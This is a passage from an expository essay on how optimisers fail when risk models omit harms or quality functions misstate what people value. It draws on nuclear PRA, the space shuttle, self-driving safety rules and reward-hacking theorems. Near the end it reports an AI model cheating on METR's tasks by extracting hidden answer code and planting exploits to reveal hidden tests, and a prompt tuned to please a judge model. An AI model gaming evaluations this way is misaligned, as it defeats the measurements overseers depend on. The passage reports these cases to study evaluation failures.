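The AWS library also did well. Priya and colleagues report no new bugs in it in their main text, but their appendix describes one function with undefined behaviour that can make it return a wrong answer. AWS's model checker had never analysed that function, because the proofs used a built-in version instead.

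The location of the remaining faults also makes them easier to look for. The components that contained the distributed-systems bugs were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed, and tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers could test a selection contract's three clauses and surrounding code in the same way in a reasonable amount of time. The assumption that H(c) ≤ R(c) would be much harder to check. Testing the optimiser cannot settle it, and it is false whenever R omits a harm that takes the true risk above the estimate.

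## When the risk model leaves out real harms

A risk model can be wrong because one of its numbers is inaccurate, its equations have the wrong form, or it leaves something out. Nuclear engineers have good reason to distinguish these faults, because the accidents they study are very rare, so they can correct their estimates only slowly from experience.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

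A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a reactor starts from events that could set off an accident, traces how each might develop, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that end in damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on PRAs in its decisions. Its guide to their uncertainties, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), first sets aside the randomness of events such as pump failures, which a PRA is designed to represent. It then divides doubt about whether the assessment itself is right into three types.

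- Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, such as a failure rate. For the dispatcher it might be the collision rate at one junction.
- Model uncertainty arises when there are several ways to represent something and no consensus on which is right. Nuclear engineers have this problem with the seals of a coolant pump that has lost its cooling. The dispatcher's analysts might disagree about whether collisions rise in proportion to traffic or faster.
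- Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the model does not account for. Injuries to pedestrians, which the dispatcher's R does not count, belong here.

The boundaries between these kinds of error are not sharp. Drouin and colleagues concede that changing a parameter can subtly change the model's form. An omission can also look like a parameter error, since a model without pedestrians gives the same totals as one with the pedestrian injury rate fixed at zero. In practice, an omission differs a good deal from a written zero, because a reviewer can see the zero and question it.

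Analysts treat the three types differently. They give an uncertain parameter a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation, and they rerun the assessment under rival modelling assumptions. For a known omission, they can extend the model or use a bounding analysis to show that the missing item would be too small to matter even on pessimistic assumptions. Drouin and colleagues point out that a bounding analysis is possible only for known omissions. For unknown ones, analysts use other methods, such as safety margins.

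### The dangerous set

The dangerous set contains every candidate c with R(c) ≤ b and H(c) > b. These candidates pass the test even though their true risk exceeds the budget. Any kind of error in R can put a candidate in this set.

The table below adds pedestrian injuries to the route example, again with invented figures. H is the sum of the two risk columns, which assumes that R is accurate for collisions, that there are no other harms, that no event is counted in both columns, and that an injured pedestrian counts as much as a collision.

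| Route | Q (minutes saved) | R (collisions per 100,000 trips) | Pedestrian injuries per 100,000 trips (not in R) | H | H within b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| B | 15 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | yes |
| C | 18 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | no |
| D | 20 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | no |
| E | 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | yes |

The optimiser returns C, whose true risk is 5.6, nearly three times the budget. B was the right choice, because it is the fastest of the three routes within the budget on H and takes only three minutes longer than C. The theorem still holds, since Q and R have not changed.

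The premise needed to apply the proof to real harm, H(c) ≤ R(c), is false for all five routes, because each has some pedestrian injuries, which R omits. Yet only C is in the dangerous set. R also underestimates B's harm, but only by 0.1, and B had 0.2 to spare under the budget. So a risk model can leave out real harms and still be good enough if the omitted harm is small compared with the room left under the budget.

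When R is incomplete, a tighter budget does not always lead to a safer route. If the dispatcher tightens the budget from 2 to 1.6, the optimiser still returns C. If the dispatcher loosens it to 3, the optimiser returns D, and the true risk falls from 5.6 to 3.2. If every route had carried the same 0.5 pedestrian injuries, lowering b to 1.5 would have corrected for them exactly. But the missing harm is concentrated on one route, and the dispatcher cannot tell from R which one.

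### A parameter error for comparison

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. One rule sets how far a car must stay behind the car in front. It supposes that the lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the following car accelerates as hard as it can for its whole response time and only then brakes, at the lowest rate it can be relied on to achieve. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets out the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

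d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2β) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car, w the speed of the lead car, ρ the response time, a the following car's maximum acceleration, β its minimum braking and B the lead car's maximum braking. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

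Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The gap between them must be 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Suppose the following car's brakes are worn and can slow it at only 2 m/s², while the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s². The third term doubles to 121, and the required gap becomes 117 metres. In the worst case the rule describes, a car that had kept the 56.5-metre gap would hit the stopped car ahead at about 56 km/h. If rain had instead halved the braking of both cars, the required gap would be 92 metres.

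*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, includes separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. Both assume limits on acceleration, braking and response time, so neither covers a car whose brakes are weaker than assumed.

So far this resembles the dispatcher's problem, except that β is in the formula. An engineer can see that the answer depends on braking, test the brakes, and work out how much a bad value would matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulators will need to help settle the parameter values. By contrast, an analyst could vary every input to the dispatcher's R over its whole range and never see a pedestrian injury in the total.

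RSS also has an omission, which its designers declare. A car hemmed in on all sides cannot stop another car from hitting it, so they aim to guarantee that a car never *causes* an accident. The guarantee excludes accidents that are other drivers' fault, though these hurt passengers just as much. In NUREG-1855's terms this is a known omission, and anyone comparing the guarantee with the total risk of a journey can allow for it.

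### How harms drop out of a model

Drouin and colleagues give several reasons why a risk model may omit a contributor to risk. Analysts may have no method for modelling it, or may lack the resources to do so. They may believe it is negligible, as with fires started by an earthquake. They may not have recognised it, or may disagree about how to include it. PRAs typically leave out, for example, the effects of ageing equipment and of how an organisation runs its plant.

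A risk model can also miss a harm because it makes a false assumption about the environment. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations.

A risk model learned from data may leave out a harm that nobody decided to exclude. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, and some world models keep only the information they need to predict reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For instance, a model trained to predict delivery times might not distinguish an empty pavement from a crowded one if both lead to the same delivery time. The paper therefore distinguishes between a model that is sufficient for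 the task and one that is sufficient for safety.

### The space shuttle

Measuring how much a risk model missed requires an old estimate and a later one that includes what people have learned since. NASA has both for the space shuttle, which flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, along with both crews.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA put the probability of losing a shuttle at 1 in 10,000, according to Bryan O'Connor, who later became its director of shuttle operations (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Los Angeles Times). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects other estimates, which a longer version of the paper describes in detail. In 1982 a contractor used engineering judgement to estimate the probability at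 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another analyst made more use of data and estimated it at about 1 in 35.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reassessed the earlier flights using the PRA that NASA had built after the Columbia accident. It put the probability of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12, more than 80 times the top of the 1982 range and about three times the 1983 estimate.

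The hindsight figure also comes from a model and may be too high. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without a loss would have been only about 12%. But 1 in 10,000 is far harder to defend, because if that had been the risk throughout, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 11,000.

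Hamlin found that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after an accident had made a cause obvious. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to the retrospective estimate. Changes like this could leave a risk assessment seriously incomplete within a year, even if it had been complete enough before.

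It is less clear how much of the error was due to omission. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the risk that a detailed PRA would have shown just before Challenger's last flight, without knowledge gained from the two accidents. The actual risk was about five times higher. The team describes the hazards behind both accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew that the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, could fail in the cold, and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated the danger, partly because earlier flights had gone well and partly because nobody had properly validated the models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. Much of the fivefold gap therefore looks like parameter and model error. The shuttle is evidence that risk estimates can be far too low, but weaker evidence that unlisted harms are the usual reason.

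Risk models can also overestimate risk. In the Apollo years, General Electric produced a full numerical assessment for NASA that put the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home at less than 5%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. Six of the seven missions that set out to land did so and returned safely. The experience strengthened NASA's preference for careful design over quantitative risk analysis, and it carried that preference into the shuttle programme.

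### Reactor accidents

Nuclear power offers a more direct test of whether a risk model is complete. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern, full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for US commercial reactors. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

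They then sort the accidents by cause. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked adequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor the 1975 study had not included. At Chernobyl the operators took actions they should not have, a kind of error that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, so the study did reasonably well on the kind of accident it had modelled, and the excess came from causes it had left out.

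Three accidents are weak evidence for this. Even if the predicted rate had been correct, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that time. The study dealt with American reactors, but Chernobyl had a Soviet design. Fukushima is counted as one accident, although three of its cores melted.

Fukushima is also hard to classify. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off power to its cooling systems. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would call this an underappreciated risk, but reply that a single accident cannot rule out bad luck with an extremely rare event. The case for calling it underappreciated is stronger than that reply suggests. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences was possible, but it treated the result as provisional and asked for further study. A reviewer checking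 the list of hazards would have found tsunamis on it, but the defences did not allow for one that high.

### What a safety margin can do

Benjamin and colleagues suggest allowing for missing risks with a margin, which they express as a multiple of the known risk. They derive the multiples mainly from the early flights of the shuttle and several families of rocket:

- 0 for a system with at least 125 flights or comparable cycles of use, once its risk has clearly levelled off;
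- about 1 for a new system with familiar technology, little time pressure and managers who put safety first;
- about 4 for conditions like those of the early shuttle;
- up to 9 for new technology that people develop under extreme time pressure.

They note that most of their data come from space programmes. Even so, a rough multiple based on some historical data is better than the usual practice of adding nothing, which amounts to assuming that the missing risks are small.

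A margin works less well when an optimiser chooses between candidates. With a margin of k, a route is admissible only if (1 + k) × R(c) ≤ b. If the dispatcher sets k at 0.2, R(c) must be at most about 1.67. That excludes B, which was safe, but keeps C, and the optimiser returns C. At k = 1, only A and E are left, and the optimiser returns A, with a true risk of 1.5. At k = 4, no route is admissible and the optimiser abstains.

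The margin of 1 worked here only because the routes it removed happened to include C. A margin removes candidates in order of their estimated risk, starting with the highest. If C's collision rate had been 0.8, the same margin would have let it through. The rocket data support a multiple for a whole system but don't show how the missing risk is spread over the options.

### Can a list of harms be complete?

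Adding a last row, "anything else", makes any list of harms complete. But the number R gives each route then has to cover that row too, and nobody has data for it, so a safety margin is in effect a guess at the row's value.

Some researchers have tried to prove that the gap is unavoidable. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short paper for the AI ethics conference AIES, argues from information theory that any specification of a concept like "harm" is incomplete. The argument treats what is really harmful as a random variable O and the AI system's specification as another variable S. The entropy of O, Ent(O), is the average number of bits one needs to report its value. The mutual information I(O;S) is the number of those bits that one learns from S. Young's claim is that if harm is ambiguous or depends on context, so that Ent(O)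 > 0, then

I(O;S) < Ent(O).

I(O;S) is defined as Ent(O) − Ent(O|S), where Ent(O|S) is the doubt about O that remains once S is known, so I(O;S) < Ent(O) exactly when S leaves some doubt about O. Young derives this strict inequality from the premise that O is external to the system and from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. But that theorem establishes only "less than or equal to". If O is the result of a fair coin toss and S is an accurate record of it, both sides equal one bit. To get "less than", Young has to assume that the specification leaves some doubt about what is harmful, which is nearly the conclusion. The paper is a three-page summary of ongoing work and contains no proof, so a fuller version may defend the assumption. The assumption is plausible for Young's example of harm in medicine, which is a contested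 concept.

Even then, a rule can lack information about harm without permitting any. Suppose there are four equally likely situations and acting is harmful in one of them, so Ent(O) is about 0.81 bits. A cautious rule that forbids acting in two situations, including the harmful one, carries only about 0.31 bits of this information but permits no harm. A rule that permits acting only in the harmful situation carries all 0.81 bits, because anyone who knew it was backwards could work out which situation is harmful. Young proposes the ratio of I(O;S) to Ent(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. On that measure, the backwards rule gets a perfect score and the cautious rule gets 0.38. A selection contract needs the dangerous set to be empty, and a risk model that overestimates harm can achieve that without representing harm perfectly.

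The second claim uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string of bits x. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an input, an AI system's output and a safety policy as a single string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Let T be a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. Hasan's theorem is that for every sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

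The proof is correct. Suppose T proved statements of the form "K(x) is greater than n" for arbitrarily large n. Then a program could search through T's proofs until it found one of these statements for a given n, and print the x it mentions. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log n bits. For large n the program is much shorter than n bits, so K(x) is less than n. But T proves only true statements, so K(x) is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

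The argument does not need P. Without it, the same steps show that T cannot prove "K(x) > n", a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Hasan then draws the corollary, about P alone, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove that a case complies without proving that it is complex.

A trivial policy refutes the corollary. Let a string x comply exactly when its first bit is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and some of them are arbitrarily complex. Yet checking the first bit proves that a string complies. More generally, if a program can always decide in finite time whether a case complies, a modest formal theory can certify every compliant case by following the program's steps. The test R(c) ≤ b on a finite list is of this kind,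 at least when a program can compute R. Policies about unlimited behaviour are different because no program can decide in general whether another program will ever perform a given action, and no theory of Hasan's kind can prove every true statement that a program never will. But these limits have been known since the 1930s and do not depend on how complex the individual case is.

Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. That can save the verifier work, but there is no proof to attach when T contains none. The theorem also takes the policy as given, so it has no bearing on whether the policy covers every harm.

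A third result, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), is a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a specified reward function must carry to meet a safety threshold. The bound depends partly on how reliably an agent with full knowledge of the world could bring about an outcome. It also assumes that the true values of the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing how bad one outcome is gives no information about the others. That may be a reasonable way to represent ignorance about an agent that can bring about almost anything, but it describes van routes poorly. An injury on one street is about as bad as an injury on another, and a short rule such as "count every injured person" covers thousands of cases. A large bound for an agent that can bring about almost anything therefore does not apply to the dispatcher.

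Harm could be defined in general terms instead of by a list. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two families of definition. On the causal account, a decision harms someone if it causes them harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. But both are defined relative to a causal model, so if the model has no variable for pedestrians, neither definition will count an injury to a pedestrian as harm.

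In a narrow domain, people can settle what counts as harm by defining it. The dispatcher could define harm as any injury that the police record in an incident involving the van. Somebody could then go through the records to check whether a list of injury types covers that definition. The definition leaves out other harms, such as exhaust fumes outside a nursery, but other people can see that decision and dispute it.

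The dispatcher could also drop the list of causes and count every recorded injury on each route. That would have picked up the pedestrians on C even if nobody had thought of them but, as with Seldonian algorithms, rare harms need a lot of data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and that the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They also argue that a simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving policy accurately and still be wrong about another, because the new policy makes some odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and that the simulator does not model. Likewise, if no van had ever driven C, the dispatcher could learn little about it from years of injury records on A and B.

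## When the quality function leaves out what people value

Even if R were perfect and so kept the chosen candidate's true risk within the budget, a faulty Q could still lead to a poor choice. When R is incomplete, a faulty Q can also favour candidates whose harms R does not count.

### Omissions, wrong weights and stand-ins

A quality function can be defective in three ways.

- It omits something people value. The dispatcher's Q counts minutes saved but not whether parcels arrive undamaged.
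- It gives things the wrong weights. If Q adds up minutes and litres of fuel saved, it may treat a litre as worth one minute when the firm would give up five minutes for it.
- It measures a stand-in that can go up without the thing itself. If Q counts parcels scanned as delivered, a driver can raise it by scanning parcels that are still in the van.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested similar defects. The researchers built nine faulty reward functions, trained agents on them, and measured how well the agents did on the true reward. One function measured traffic speed only near the point where a road merges. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as they became more capable.

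*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a proxy measure of quality that failed in a working system. The system identified defects and explained its findings, and a second language model judged the explanations. Revising the prompt to copy vocabulary the judge favoured raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

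### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a powerful optimiser uses a quality function that omits something people value. In the model, a person's true utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. The attributes all draw on one shared resource, so once it runs out, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

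The person cannot describe everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy objective that counts only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or indefinitely if the proxy has no maximum.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its floor. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. This happens even if the robot is not hostile to the uncounted attributes, because lowering them does not reduce the proxy.

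An example with two attributes shows what this does to utility. A delivery firm values speed, x, and careful handling, y, and scores an ordinary service as 0 on each. Drivers have limited time, so x + y ≤ 4. True utility is

U = (1 − 2⁻ˣ) + (1 − 2⁻ʸ)

With this formula, the first point above ordinary on either attribute adds 0.5 and the next adds 0.25, but the first point below ordinary subtracts 1 and the next subtracts 2 more. Q depends only on speed. The firm starts at the first row of the table, and the optimiser moves it down the rows.

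| Speed (x), which is also Q | Care (y) | True utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

Q rises at every step, but true utility rises only at the first, because the firm starts with plenty of care and little speed, so a point of speed is worth more than a point of care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that small increases in the proxy raise true utility if the proxy consists of the attributes on which an extra unit of the resource would do most good and the robot wastes nothing. A short trial can therefore make an incomplete Q look better than it is.

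How far utility eventually falls depends on how low care can go. If care has a floor of 0, utility ends at 0.94. With a floor of −4 it ends at −14, and with a floor of −7 at about −126. The second theorem generalises this by showing that, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy takes utility to that level or below if the floor is low enough.

This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches states that are either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns like those in the example, along with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.

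A shared resource does not by itself make utility fall. If the firm's utility were x + y, each point taken from care would add an equally valuable point of speed, and utility would stay at 4 however far the optimiser went.

Many systems also cannot approach the limit that "arbitrarily low" describes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 for each. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, full optimisation raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The total falls to about 14.1, which is a substantial loss but not a catastrophe.

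*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth found the theorem insightful but argued that it covers too few proxies, because a proxy might respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility. Cross and colleagues therefore built a similar model in which the proxy must be sensitive to all the attributes, and found a condition under which catastrophic proxies still exist. So including every attribute in Q does not guarantee safety.

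### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise however the search proceeds. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

where V₁ and V₂ are the expected totals under the two functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable. Moving to a policy with a higher proxy total can then never lower the true total, though it may leave it unchanged.

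Their example is a robot that cleans some combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen.

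Wrong weights can be harmless too. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 never reverses the true order. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, which are truly worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

These harmless cases disappear if the robot may randomise. Under the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom, a policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, has a proxy total of 0.5 and a true total of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy total of 0 and a true total of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy above the second, even though the second has the higher true total.

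Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have weights that point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies close to the best on the proxy are considered, because that set contains enough random policies for the proof to work.

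The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies. If the policies don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true reward. But the proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, so a designer can't use it to check whether the Q they have written is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a policy with a low proxy total and a high true total as evidence of hackability even if no search would find it. For example, they consider it unlikely that a robot learning to wash dishes would solve climate change along the way. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

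*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. A proxy can more easily be unhackable in this sense in practice, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy achieves this under its assumptions.

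A high correlation between the quality function and what people value offers little protection when the optimiser returns only the top-scoring option. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model gives one of three answers. A faulty reward gives 60% of its weight to how acceptable the answer is and 40% to an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Faulty reward |
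|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88, and the average acceptability is about 0.74. An optimiser that picks the answer with the highest reward always returns answer 3, the worst of the three.

### Choosing from a short list

The dispatcher's problem violates several assumptions of these theorems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot can always give up a little of an uncounted attribute to gain some of a counted one. With five fixed routes, that trade may not be possible, since the fastest route may also have the smoothest surface. The result about random policies does not apply either, because the contract returns one route from a finite list.

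The possible loss is also limited. Suppose C has a rough surface that damages parcels, and the damage cancels out eight of the 18 minutes C saves. Its true value is then 10 minutes, while A, B and E keep their 12, 15 and 9. The optimiser returns C, and the firm loses five minutes compared with B. No mistake in Q could make the loss exceed six minutes, the difference between the best and worst admissible routes.

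Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot optimises the proxy completely. Many practical programs stop at a good solution, but clause 2 of the contract guarantees complete optimisation over the list, so the contract fits this assumption more closely than most real systems do. The proof therefore ensures that the optimiser will find the highest-scoring candidate even when its score is high only because of a mistake in Q.

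Cross and colleagues consider a finite world in which people give each state a value from 0 to 1, and an optimiser uses a value function that disagrees with theirs on some states. If people give no state a 1 and don't value all states equally, a value function that scores only one state wrongly can be catastrophic, meaning that optimising it leads to the worst state.

They illustrate this with software that controls two railway switches. People score the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, which makes them collide. A value function could match the first three scores but give the collision 1.0, and an optimiser using that function would cause the crash.

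If people score some states as perfect, it takes more mistakes to make the function catastrophic. A wrongly scored state can then only tie with the perfect ones, so the function must also underrate every perfect state. In either case, the theorem proves that a catastrophic function exists within a given number of mistakes but does not estimate how likely it is. If the single mistake had been to score "both straight on" at 1.0, it would have done no harm.

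*The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a more modest result that applies to short lists. When the training reward omits a term of the true reward, the policy that maximises the training reward can be strictly worse than another policy on the true reward. This happened with the damaged parcels, and the result does not depend on floors or continuous trades.

Practical experience also suggests that most faults in Q are tolerable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges that most known cases of agents exploiting a faulty objective have been benign, and that designers can typically correct the objective. In that paper's model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from an agent competent enough to reach extreme outcomes. A program choosing between five routes has little opportunity to reach such outcomes. If other software generated thousands of routes for it by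 changing one street at a time, the list would include many more small trade-offs between what Q counts and what it omits, and the worst route would probably be worse.

### How Q and R interact

A harm can appear in R, in Q, in both or in neither. The table uses the dispatcher's five routes and the budget of 2. Where Q includes collisions, it subtracts a number of minutes for each predicted collision per 100,000 trips.

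| Where the harm counts | Effect on the choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R only | The harm has a cap, but nothing in Q rewards staying below it. | The optimiser returns C, with 1.6 predicted collisions, and would still return it at 2.0. |
| Q only | The optimiser trades the harm against benefits without a cap. | If Q subtracts one minute per collision and there is no budget, the optimiser returns D, with 3.0. |
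| R and Q | The harm has a cap, and Q discourages it below the cap. | If Q subtracts nine minutes per collision, the optimiser returns E, with 0.5. |
| Neither | The harm costs the optimiser nothing. | The optimiser returns C, with 4.0 pedestrian injuries. |

Including a harm in both functions does not always change the result. If Q subtracted only one minute per collision, the optimiser would still return C under the budget, because C's score would fall only from 18 minutes to 16.4. The weight has to reflect how much people want to avoid the harm, and a badly chosen weight is one of the three defects of Q.

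The budget limits only R's total. If R added collisions and pedestrian injuries together, the optimiser could still choose a route with more injuries and fewer collisions, as long as the sum stayed within the budget. A firm that wanted to limit each harm would need a separate budget for each.

### Scores that reward cheating and scores that reject good work

The definition of quality can greatly affect measurements of AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, uses software tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete half the time.

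In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests.

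METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour in the tests was the same. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range where METR trusts its task suite.

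METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This sensibly includes the misbehaviour in the quality function, but it penalises only the cheating that METR detects. According to Transformer, a time horizon of 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A firm that used time horizons as Q when choosing a model could therefore choose a different one if it changed a single scoring rule.

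An audit of another test found the opposite error, in which good work received a low score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model is given a description of a problem and changes the code to solve it. The change counts as correct only if the code passes tests hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

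The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not, and in 18.8% they checked for features it did not mention. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so many valid solutions failed. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three faults. Its description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

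OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If every problem outside the audit were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty.

Tests this strict can reward memory. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved the problem, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A model that understood the task equally well but had never seen that release would probably have failed.

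OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some tests again reject correct work, but others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Low coverage was the problem human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated agents put the figure at 4.1%.

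Underrating and overrating candidates affect a selection contract differently. If Q underrates the best candidate, the optimiser returns the next best on Q, and the loss may be small. If Q overrates a bad candidate enough, the optimiser returns it. Underrating many good candidates also makes the optimiser more likely to return an overrated one. These errors can occur even if every score is computed exactly as Q defines it. Random error in the scores is a separate problem, which grows with the number of candidates.

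### Hard constraints and a crude Q

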